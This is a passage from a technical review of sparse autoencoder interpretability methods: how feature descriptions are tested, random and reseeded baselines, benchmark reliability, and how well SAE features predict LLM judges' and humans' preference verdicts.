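Zhang and Wang show how an incomplete description of a feature can escape detection. In their hypothetical example, a feature is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but its description mentions only Socrates. The two kinds of mention together make up 0.01% of a collection of text. A random test sample will probably contain neither, so a grader that labels every text "inactive" gets a perfect score.

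Both studies of answer pairs avoid this problem by testing only on pairs where the feature is active. But a narrow description can still pass. Suppose it covers a share s of the active pairs, the grader gets all of those right and answers "neither" for the rest, and positive and negative activations are equally common and the same size. The correlation is then √s. A description that covers half the pairs scores 0.71. One that covers only 10 of the 300 scores about 0.18, which is roughly the minimum for passing.

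Wedgwood and colleagues tell the grader to choose A or B whenever possible, which helps a little here. If the grader guesses on the pairs that the description doesn't cover, the expected correlation is s, the share of pairs covered, instead of √s. A description that covers half the pairs would then score 0.5 on average.

The opposite error is a description that covers more than the feature does, which can result from feature absorption. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on words starting with S, except "short" and "small". The description "starts with S" is too broad for this feature, even though it is correct for every word that activates it.

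Testing a description only on active pairs can't show that it is too broad, because the exceptions are pairs where the activation is zero. A warmth feature that is inactive on congratulations could be labeled "warm" and still score highly, and the audit would overstate how widely its result applies. O'Neill and colleagues included inactive examples, but random abstracts seldom include the near misses that would reveal the problem.

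Zhang and Wang propose a more demanding test. The grader sees three texts, one that activates the feature weakly, one moderately and one strongly, and uses only the description to rank them by activation. The score is the share of trials in which the grader gets the whole order right. Random guessing would score one in six. They tried the test on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped the medium and high levels. Their test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. An older method based on predicting the activation level did so for 67, and methods that only test whether a feature is active did so for at most 22.

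For SAEs from real language models, graders ranked all three texts correctly in roughly 62–64% of trials. The descriptions evidently carry information about weaker activations but leave much unexplained. A similar test for difference features could use pairs with strongly negative, near-zero and strongly positive activations.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to. They call descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations. If the auditor then labels every pair directly for the described concept, it does no harm if the description is narrower or broader than the feature.

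## Whether the features are real: random baselines and repeated training

Someone who calls a feature "real" may mean that it has a good description, that training produced it, or that it would appear again in another training run. A description can predict a feature's activations without explaining where the feature came from.

A feature can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose feature 7 has the description "offers reassurance". A random direction might separate reassuring answers from the rest by chance, and the description would then pass its test even though training had contributed nothing. Or training might have produced the feature only because of its starting weights, and a second run might produce well-described features for congratulations and emotional language but none for reassurance. A feature could also recur in every run without anyone being able to describe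 it. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence across runs doesn't by itself validate a feature's meaning.

### SAEs with random parts

If learning is what makes features useful, an SAE that can't learn part of its dictionary should do much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three restricted SAEs:

- A frozen decoder keeps every dictionary direction at its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
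- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more.
- A frozen encoder keeps the encoder's rows random, so the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used internal states of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features:

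| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The second row gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature, where guessing would score 0.5. For the third row, the researchers replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score is high if the language model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

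GPT-4o mini described each of 200 features from up to 15 texts that strongly activated it, then used the description to distinguish 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is based on the best baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder comes closest at detecting concepts, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest at everything else. In tests with three runs per SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. With so few runs, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

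The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from where it started. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of reaching any given concept's direction exactly. But a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can end up 53 degrees away, at a cosine similarity of 0.6, which may be enough to detect the concept. Under a tighter limit of 0.95, it could reach a similarity of only about 0.31, yet editing still scored 0.68 and concept detection 0.64. The freedom to turn therefore explains some of the baseline's success, but probably not all of it.

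The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for descriptions, because a description has to predict activations, which the encoder computes, and both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Training evidently makes features much easier to describe, but a fair number of features from a random encoder still seem meaningful.

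The results were worse on artificial data, for which the researchers built inputs with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features that generated the data.

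### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, and trained ordinary SAEs on the internal states of the original and randomised models. A language model then wrote descriptions of the features and used them to decide whether marked words in a text were the ones that activated a given feature.

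The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped, but they were further apart for small models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word given to a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word never had the same representation twice. Scores then fell almost to chance. The test therefore detects more than noise, but a high score doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

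SAEs trained on randomised models are probably picking up the identity of words. Even a random network usually gives the same word similar internal states, so an SAE can find a feature for it. In the randomised models, features tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens, while in the trained models, features in later layers were active on more. A feature that responds to a single word is very easy to describe, and averaging the scores of many such features hides the lack of more abstract ones.

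In an audit, a feature that responds to the word "congratulations" could be wrongly described as "congratulates the user". To tell the two apart, the test would need answers that congratulate the user without using the word, such as "Well done on getting the job", and answers that use the word for something else, such as explaining how to write a congratulations card. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider tests with such difficult negative examples to be among the stronger kinds of evidence for a description.

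Random models don't always do this well. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess games in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are already rare and tied to particular words.

### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed, the number that determines the initial random weights.

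The features of separate runs don't share a numbering, so the researchers paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's rows and once on the dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. After seven more runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs.

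Many unshared features had good descriptions. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature matched with it in the other run, at a similarity of about 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. By contrast, both runs had a feature for percent signs. Features found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a high score for one feature doesn't guarantee that it will appear in another run.

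Overlap between runs fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in both runs. The low overlap is therefore partly due to current SAE designs and sizes.

### More data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether more data makes features reproducible. They trained SAEs on the internal states for 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched their features to those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. These are the shares for Gemma-2-2B:

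| Tokens | BatchTopK (%) | ReLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

At 25 million tokens, five in six BatchTopK features didn't match. But reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, and description scores showed no consistent trend, so those two measures alone would not have revealed that 25 million tokens were too few.

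The similarity threshold accounts for much of the mismatch. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder already gave the same partner for 66.6% of the BatchTopK features. But most of these pairs were only loosely similar, and loosely similar features can be unrelated. One pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 matched a feature for medical topics in one SAE with a feature for mathematical expressions and code in the other.

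Two details complicate the comparison. The main results don't show how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would match each other, so it is unclear how high the rising percentages could go. Also, in two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably match less well.

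Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of two such SAEs converge as data increases, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. If several dictionaries fit equally well, the two SAEs can still learn different features, however much data they are trained on.

### Canonical units and absorption

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs don't find a canonical set of features, meaning one correct and complete list in which no feature can be broken down further. Paulo and Belrose recount that a larger dictionary can split an SAE's features into more specific parts, and so can a second SAE trained on the first one's dictionary directions. They reach a similar view from their own results and treat an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the space.

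Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that features that change with the random seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. For example, two runs may recover the same plane but with different axes.

Retraining could change an audit's list of preferences without changing its predictions. Suppose one run has perpendicular directions r for reassurance and c for congratulations. Another run has (r + c)/√2, which someone might call warmth, and (r − c)/√2, which is reassurance in place of congratulations. If the judge rewards reassurance with a weight of 1 and ignores congratulations, the first run gives one preference axis. The second run gives two, each with a weight of 0.71, because r is the sum of its two directions divided by √2. Both models predict the same choices. Every direction in one run also has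 a similarity of 0.71 to a direction in the other, so the features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

Runs can also differ because of feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases that a more specific feature covers. One run's warmth feature might miss congratulations and another's might miss apologies, though both are described as "warm". Examining the pairs on which the two features disagree would reveal these gaps.

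Absorption probably isn't the main reason runs differ. It tends to get worse with longer training, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that longer training makes runs more alike. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the available test may not suit the part of the language model they studied.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Near-ties between trained SAEs and random baselines could also mean that the measures are too coarse. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared some of the scores with known features in artificial data.

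Two tests that remove selected features and measure the effect on simple classifiers did badly. When they removed 500 features, the scores fell during training, as if untrained SAEs were better. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on the artificial data. Chanin recommends using neither. The most reliable test detects named concepts across 113 datasets, but even that test distinguished poorly between similar SAEs.

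Other measures were noisy too. Chanin calculates that two single measurements of description scores should differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between trained and soft-frozen SAEs is 0.02, barely above this minimum. For detecting a concept with one feature, the minimum is 0.035, slightly more than the gap between trained and frozen-decoder SAEs. The two studies used different settings, so these minimums are only a rough guide. Chanin also couldn't check description scores against the truth, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

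The training seed also affects which settings look best. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and on several measures a different version scored best with each seed. If an auditor trains one SAE with 32 features and one with 64, then keeps the better one, the difference between them may come from the seed rather than the number of features.

### Human concept annotations

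In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used human labels for images instead of descriptions. Their SAEs decomposed image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. This setup is closer to an audit than most work on SAEs, because each embedding represents a whole image, just as a text embedding represents a whole answer.

The labels covered details of birds, such as the pattern on the breast, and objects in everyday scenes. For each label, the researchers searched for up to three features that together were active on the right images. Using several features allows for feature splitting, since "striped belly" may have one feature for stripes and another for bellies. They scored the match with F1, which is high only if the features are active on most of the labelled images and few others. They then subtracted the score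 of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance.

They also edited images to change one thing, such as giving a bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella. A second score measured whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. It was clearly positive for trained SAEs and near zero for untrained ones and for random activations. The separation is clearer than in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, but an entirely untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than one that can still learn half of its weights.

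Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features and recommend moderate sizes, though what counts as moderate depends on the images and the type of SAE. On CLIP embeddings of the bird images, the match with human labels was best at 512 features for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka. TopK's match kept improving up to 2,048 features, but its response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the response to edits generally stopped improving at 512 to 1,024 features, except in Matryoshka SAEs, where it improved up to 2,048. In all cases, the SAEs matched the bird labels much less well than classifiers trained directly on the embeddings, so the features left out some of the information in the embeddings.

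### Whether the results apply to 32 features

Judge audits differ from nearly all of these experiments because they use 32 features instead of thousands, differences between embeddings instead of internal states, and far fewer training examples.

The small dictionary of 32 features probably helps stability, since overlap rises as dictionaries shrink. An SAE with fewer features than coordinates also has to use them for the largest differences between answers, which should be much the same in every run. But the smallest dictionary in the image study was four times as large, so this one is outside the tested range. The audits also use BatchTopK SAEs, whose features were less reproducible than those of ReLU SAEs in the study of training data.

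The amounts of data are hard to compare because neighbouring tokens in a text don't carry the same amount of information as separate pairs of answers. Wedgwood and colleagues had about 870 pairs per feature. The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens had at least 16,384 features, which gives at most about 305 tokens per feature, so the audit isn't short of data by that measure.

Random baselines also behave differently at this size. Among 73,728 random directions, some will match almost any concept by luck, but a lucky match is much less likely among 32. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, 32 random directions capture on average only 32/1,536 of the variance, or about 2%. An audit's SAE would therefore easily beat a frozen decoder at reconstruction, which would be weak evidence that its features are real.

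The danger for descriptions may be greater in an audit because the test is easier to pass. If a direction mixes 25 independent qualities in equal amounts, its correlation with each is 1/√25 = 0.2. A description that named only one of them could therefore pass WIMHF's test, which requires a correlation of only about 0.18, if the grader recognised the quality reliably. The number of descriptions that pass is hard to interpret without knowing how many would pass for random directions.

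The audits include some related checks. Movva and colleagues compared active features with random inactive ones when matching them to annotators' explanations, and they varied the dictionary size. Wedgwood and colleagues shuffled activations to test each description. These checks concern the descriptions and the settings, and none of them involved retraining an SAE of the same size from a new seed, describing random directions for comparison, or repeating the audit with another embedding model.

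A feature that appears in only one training run can still suggest a preference, which researchers can then confirm by labelling answers directly. Differences between runs are a much bigger problem for claims that a judge lacks a preference, or that one list covers its main preferences, because training with another seed might have revealed preferences that the first run missed.

### Checks that an auditor could run

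Retraining such a small SAE with several seeds takes little compute. With five seeds, the auditor would match features between each pair of runs using the Hungarian algorithm. The sign of a difference feature is arbitrary, so the matching should use absolute cosine similarity. The auditor would then refit the regression on the judge's choices for each run and record how often each preference axis reappears, with its sign adjusted to match. Reporting "found in five of five runs" beside each preference would let readers see which ones depend on the seed.

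Training an SAE on a second model's embeddings tests whether a feature depends on one company's model. The auditor can run both SAEs on the same answer pairs and match the features whose activations correlate most strongly across pairs. The auditor can't compare the features' directions, because the two models have different coordinates and often different numbers of them. A feature that appears with both models could still reflect a weakness they share, such as sensitivity to particular words.

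For a random baseline, the auditor could replace the encoder's rows with 32 random directions, drawn to vary in the same way as the real differences, and keep the same number of features active. The same writer and grader would then describe and test them. Wedgwood and colleagues found reliable descriptions for 18 of 32 features. If random directions gave 3, training would have contributed to most of the 18, but if they gave 15, the descriptions would be almost no evidence that training had contributed.

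One random baseline is a new SAE trained on the differences between answers to different questions, paired at random. Most of its features should describe topics, and any that also occur in the original SAE describe broad differences between texts, such as prose versus lists. A second baseline keeps the original pairs but shuffles the judge's verdicts among them. This removes any real link between the verdicts and the answers, so the number of preference axes that still appear estimates how many false ones the procedure produces.

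## How much of a judge's choices the features predict

Even a stable feature with an accurate description may be unrelated to a judge's choices. Wedgwood and colleagues measured the connection in a study they presented in April 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They fitted a logistic regression to all of a method's features and tested how well it predicted a judge's verdicts on new pairs. They compared five methods, each limited to 32 features, so the results also show how much predictive power an auditor loses by using features that people can read.

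### The judges and their verdicts

The 27,734 pairs come from Community Alignment, PRISM and LMArena. Where several pairs had the same question, the researchers kept one at random. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview then judged the pairs, with the answers in random order. The judging instructions came from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
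|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human choice | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Average agreement with the other judges | 81.9% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Verdicts for the second answer | 53.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |

People chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, but all three judges favoured it, Claude by a wide margin. Because the order was random, the content of the answers can't predict the effect of this bias on the verdicts. The regression's constant can account for the average bias, but it shifts every predicted chance in the same direction without changing their ranking, so ROC-AUC stays the same.

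Position bias therefore slightly limits how well any set of features can predict a judge's choices. Suppose Claude automatically picked the second answer in 22% of pairs and judged the rest on their content, which would produce the 61% in the table. A model that always predicted the answer Claude would choose on content alone would still have a ROC-AUC of about 0.91. The same calculation gives about 0.97 for GPT-5.1.

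### Five ways to get 32 features

Difference PCA applies PCA to the embedding differences and keeps the first 32 axes. Neither this method nor the difference SAE uses the verdicts to build its features.

The third method starts from an SAE with 128 features and selects 32 of them with Lasso, which fits a logistic regression by minimising

−log-likelihood + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₁₂₈|).

The first term is small when the model gives high probabilities to the judge's actual choices. The second is another L1 penalty, on the regression weights. It sets a feature's weight to exactly zero if including the feature would reduce the first term by less than it would add to the penalty. A larger λ removes more features. This selection is the only step that uses the judge's verdicts.

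The last two methods, supervised PCA and supervised SAE, begin by training a network to predict the verdicts. For a question embedding p and an answer embedding r, its input is

[p; r; p ⊙ r; |p − r|],

where p ⊙ r multiplies matching coordinates and |p − r| takes the absolute difference of each pair of coordinates. This gives 4 × 1,536 = 6,144 numbers. The network reduces them to 512, then 128, then 32, and finally to a single score. It scores each answer separately, as a reward model does, and the difference between the two scores determines the predicted chance that the judge chooses one over the other. Training raises the probability of the choices that the judge actually made.

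The layer of 32 numbers is a concept bottleneck, because everything that affects the score must pass through it. Supervised PCA and supervised SAE decompose this layer instead of the original embeddings. In the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, people label the concepts, and training matches each number in the layer to one of them. The judge study has no such labels, so the 32 numbers can represent anything that helps with prediction.

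### Readable features and accurate predictions

The table gives the ROC-AUC for GPT-5.1's verdicts. A feature counts as interpretable if its description passes the permutation test. The last three methods produce different features for each judge, so their counts are given as ranges.

| Method | Uses verdicts to build or select features | Uses the question | Interpretable features | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
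| Difference PCA | No | No | 4 | 0.63 |
| Difference SAE | No | No | 18 | 0.61 |
| Larger SAE with Lasso | Yes | No | 7–17 | 0.63 |
| Supervised PCA | Yes | Yes | 0–4 | 0.81 |
| Supervised SAE | Yes | Yes | 4–6 | 0.81 |

Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that SAE methods find many more interpretable features while remaining competitive at prediction. The difference SAE is competitive with difference PCA, with a ROC-AUC only 0.02 lower. With about 5,500 test pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.008. But the difference SAE predicts far worse than both supervised methods.

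Lasso recovers the 0.02 by choosing features for their predictive power. It does not give any judge more interpretable features than the 18 from the smaller SAE, probably because the features that predict best are not always the easiest to describe.

SAEs also produce more readable features than PCA on human preference data. For the conference version of WIMHF, Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with either 32 principal components or the 32 embedding coordinates that varied most. Averaged over seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 SAE features had descriptions that passed their test, compared with 12.7 of the raw coordinates and 4.9 of the principal components. The average correlation between descriptions and activations was 0.33 for the SAE, 0.20 for raw coordinates and 0.13 for PCA.

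The result for raw coordinates is surprising, because nothing in an embedding model's training ties a coordinate to a concept. The average correlation for their descriptions is close to the minimum of about 0.18 needed to pass, so many of the 12.7 descriptions probably fit only loosely. The comparison supports the claim that the SAE is the most readable of the three methods, but it suggests that the number of passing descriptions overstates how many clear concepts a method has found.

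The supervised methods have few interpretable features because their network's score depends on only one direction in the bottleneck. The score is a weighted sum of the layer's 32 numbers, and the weights define this direction, which runs from "less likely to be chosen" to "more likely to be chosen". An auditor could predict the judge's choices just as well from that direction alone, but would not learn what makes the judge choose an answer. PCA with all 32 axes rotates the layer and loses no information, so the final regression can reproduce the network's score. Supervised PCA's ROC-AUC is therefore essentially the same as the network's.

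### The gap between 0.63 and 0.81

Wedgwood and colleagues report that supervision improves prediction by 138%. This figure compares how far each ROC-AUC is above 0.5, the score for guessing. The supervised methods score 0.81 and the best unsupervised result is 0.63, so their margins above chance are 0.31 and 0.13, and the first is about 2.38 times the second. The ROC-AUC itself rises by only 29%. The 138% is also sensitive to rounding because the unsupervised margin is so small. With the scores known to two decimals, the true figure could be anywhere from about 126% to 152%.

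The researchers attribute the gap to a nonlinear relation between embeddings and verdicts. For example, a judge might penalise an answer with no warmth but ignore any warmth beyond a minimum. A regression on difference features adds the same amount for every increase in warmth, while the network scores each answer separately and can learn that the benefit levels off.

However, the network also receives the question, which the difference methods do not. This could improve predictions even without a curved relation between the answer's embedding and its score. If a linear model includes the products p ⊙ r, coordinate i contributes

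(bᵢ + cᵢpᵢ)(rᵢᴬ − rᵢᴮ)

to the comparison between answers A and B. The weight on each coordinate now depends on the question, so the model could favour warmth for nervous users and penalise it for calm ones. If all the weights cᵢ are equal, the products add up to the cosine similarity between question and answer, and the model can reward relevance.

A third difference is that the supervised methods choose their 32 dimensions to predict verdicts, while PCA and the difference SAE choose theirs to reconstruct embeddings.

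Results for human choices suggest that neither the question nor the limit of 32 features accounts for most of the gap. Adding terms that combine question and answer raised the average ROC-AUC in WIMHF by only 0.009. On five of its datasets, a linear model using all 1,536 coordinates of the embedding difference averaged 0.703, compared with 0.672 for 32 SAE features. These results make the nonlinear explanation more plausible, but LLM judges may depend on the question more than people do.

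A direct test would be to train the same network with and without the question, and compare each version with a linear model that has the same information. Wedgwood and colleagues mention a logistic regression on the network's inputs as a baseline. That model alone cannot isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because its inputs include both the question and a nonlinear term, the absolute differences |p − r|.

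The gap may also reflect a problem with the test. The researchers trained the network on 80% of the pairs and held out 20%. They also describe an 80/20 split for the final regression, but don't say whether it was the same one. If the two splits were independent, about 80% of the regression's test pairs had already helped to train the network, so the features for those pairs would partly reflect the verdicts the regression was supposed to predict.

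The network has about 3.2 million weights and only about 22,000 training pairs, so it could memorise some verdicts. If its ROC-AUC were 0.83 on training pairs and 0.72 on new pairs, a test set with four fifths of its pairs from the training set would give about 0.81. The researchers took steps against memorisation, including randomly switching off half the hidden units during training and stopping when predictions on the held-out pairs no longer improved. If those held-out pairs were also the test pairs, this stopping rule would slightly favour the network, even with a shared split.

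This problem doesn't affect difference PCA or the difference SAE, because neither uses verdicts to build its features. Until someone repeats the comparison with a single split and a separate set of pairs for deciding when to stop, it is best to treat 0.81 as a possible overestimate.

### Prediction scores for human choices

Movva and colleagues ran a similar test on human choices, with a reward model as the reference. They trained a separate reward model for each dataset, starting from Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model instead raised accuracy on Community Alignment only from 68.6% to 68.7%. The last column shows the SAE features' improvement over 0.5 as a share of the reward model's improvement.

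| Dataset | 32 SAE features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, the SAE features also achieved 84% of the gain from the full embedding difference. The 67% and 84% are averages of the percentages for each dataset. Calculating the 67% figure from the average scores instead gives 65%.

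A high percentage doesn't mean the features explain most choices. On LMArena, they achieved 93% of the reward model's gain, but the reward model itself scored only 0.716. People's choices there may be noisy or depend on things the reward model also missed. If a better reward model scored 0.80 on the same data, the share would fall to 67% with no change in the features.

The features fail most clearly on HH-RLHF, where they score 0.202 below the reward model. A regression on the full embedding difference already scores 0.142 below it, so most of the loss comes from the embeddings or the linear model. A better SAE trained on the same inputs could recover only the remaining 0.060. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap reflects whether an answer is correct for its question.

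They also checked whether HH-RLHF gives similar features after retraining, once with a new seed and once with ModernBERT, an openly available embedding model. They matched features by the similarity of their descriptions and printed five pairs for each check, most of which are close. For example, one run had a feature for refusing "insulting or harmful content", and the other had one for refusing "harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content". This is encouraging but weak evidence of stability, because many HH-RLHF features concern refusals and clarifying questions, so similar descriptions would be easy to find. They did not report prediction scores for the new runs.

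Some of the human choices were also unusually clear. For PRISM, where participants rated several answers together, the prediction test used only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. For Reddit, the preferred comment needed at least 10 upvotes and twice as many as the other comment. Excluding close choices makes the remaining ones easier to predict and probably raises all the models' scores.

On the three datasets used in the judge study, WIMHF's separate SAEs scored between 0.671 and 0.700 at predicting human choices, while the joint SAE scored 0.61 for GPT-5.1. The lower score for GPT-5.1 is surprising because a single judge should be more consistent than many annotators with different tastes. Pooling the three datasets may have lowered the joint SAE's accuracy, and the selection of PRISM pairs may also have contributed to the gap.

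Relative to the supervised network, the difference SAE achieves about 35% (0.11/0.31) of the gain for GPT-5.1, which is about half of WIMHF's average relative to its reward model. The true share would be higher if the network's score is inflated.

### Interpreting a score near 0.65

ROC-AUC can be converted into a rough accuracy by assuming that the model's scores for the judge's two possible choices follow bell curves of equal width. A ROC-AUC of 0.65 then corresponds to predicting the judge's choice correctly about 61% of the time and explaining about 7% of the variance in its verdicts. The difference SAE's ROC-AUC of 0.61 corresponds to an accuracy of about 58%. For the reward model on Community Alignment, the conversion gives 70%, close to the measured accuracy of 68.6%.

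By comparison, the human annotator's choice correctly predicts GPT-5.1's 70% of the time, and another LLM judge's choice does so about 82% of the time. The difference SAE therefore misses much of what GPT-5.1 has in common with people and other judges. Randomness in GPT-5.1's verdicts can't explain this gap, because it would also lower GPT-5.1's agreement with the annotator and the other judge.

A judge can have a strong preference even when the overall score is low. Suppose a feature is active in one pair in ten, and the judge chooses the answer with more of it in 80% of those pairs. In all other pairs, the judge's choice is unpredictable. This feature alone gives a ROC-AUC of only about 0.56, so an auditor should examine each feature's effect and how often it is active, instead of dismissing the whole list because its combined score is low.

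The score comes from a regression on all 32 features, including the 14 without reliable descriptions, so the 18 interpretable ones probably predict somewhat less on their own. The regression also has no separate term for length, so some of its success may come from features that partly measure answer length. Comparing it with a regression on word counts alone would show how much the features add beyond length.

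With thousands of test pairs, a ROC-AUC near 0.65 is far enough above 0.5 that it is very unlikely to be luck, so an audit with that score has found some real regularities in the judge's choices. But most of the judge's behaviour remains unexplained, so the audit doesn't show that its list contains the judge's main preferences, or that a judge with no alarming features on the list is unbiased.

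## Which preferences the audits found

A ROC-AUC score covers all 32 features at once. An auditor needs the effect of each feature separately to say what a judge prefers, and the same figure for people to say that the judge differs from them. Movva and colleagues, who studied human choices, and Wedgwood and colleagues, who studied LLM judges, both report this effect as a Δ win-rate.

### Δ win-rate

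Δ win-rate uses only the pairs in which a feature is active, and only the sign of its activation. Suppose a reassurance feature is active in 1,200 pairs. In 600 of them, the first answer is more reassuring, and the judge chooses it 360 times (60%). In the other 600, the second answer is more reassuring, and the judge chooses the first answer 240 times (40%). Without a control for length, the Δ win-rate is 60 − 40 = +20 percentage points.

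This figure compares two opposite situations, so it is twice the difference between the answer's win rate and 50%. The more reassuring answer wins 60% of these pairs, 10 points above 50%. Likewise, a Δ win-rate of −30 means the answer with the feature wins about 35% of the time.

Reassuring answers may also be longer, and the judge may favour length. Here are the same invented pairs, divided by which answer is longer:

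| | First answer longer | First answer shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer more reassuring | 280 of 400 (70%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Second answer more reassuring | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |

Within each length column, reassurance adds only 10 points. The rest of the raw difference comes from length, because the more reassuring answer is longer in two thirds of the pairs.

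Real differences in length take many values, so the researchers use a logistic regression instead of two columns:

Pr(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βD + γx)

D is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is negative. The difference in word count, x, is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Δ win-rate is then the average, over all pairs in which the feature is active, of

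σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx).

In the example, x is +1 when the first answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The fit gives α ≈ −0.22, β ≈ 0.44 and γ ≈ 0.63. When the first answer is longer, the formula gives σ(0.85) − σ(0.41) = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. When it is shorter, the formula gives σ(−0.41) − σ(−0.85) = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. The length-controlled Δ win-rate is therefore +10 points.

According to the judge study's main text, Δ win-rate also holds the other features constant, but the formula in its appendix controls only for length. If the researchers used the appendix formula, each feature's measured effect includes the effects of anything besides length that tends to accompany it. A refusal, for example, often comes with an apology and a cautious tone. The effects of overlapping features then can't be added up, because some of the judge's choices would be counted more than once.

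Movva and colleagues checked one such overlap. People on LMArena disliked answers that avoided sexual content, which could have been a dislike of refusals in general. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature and when they dropped every pair containing an explicit refusal.

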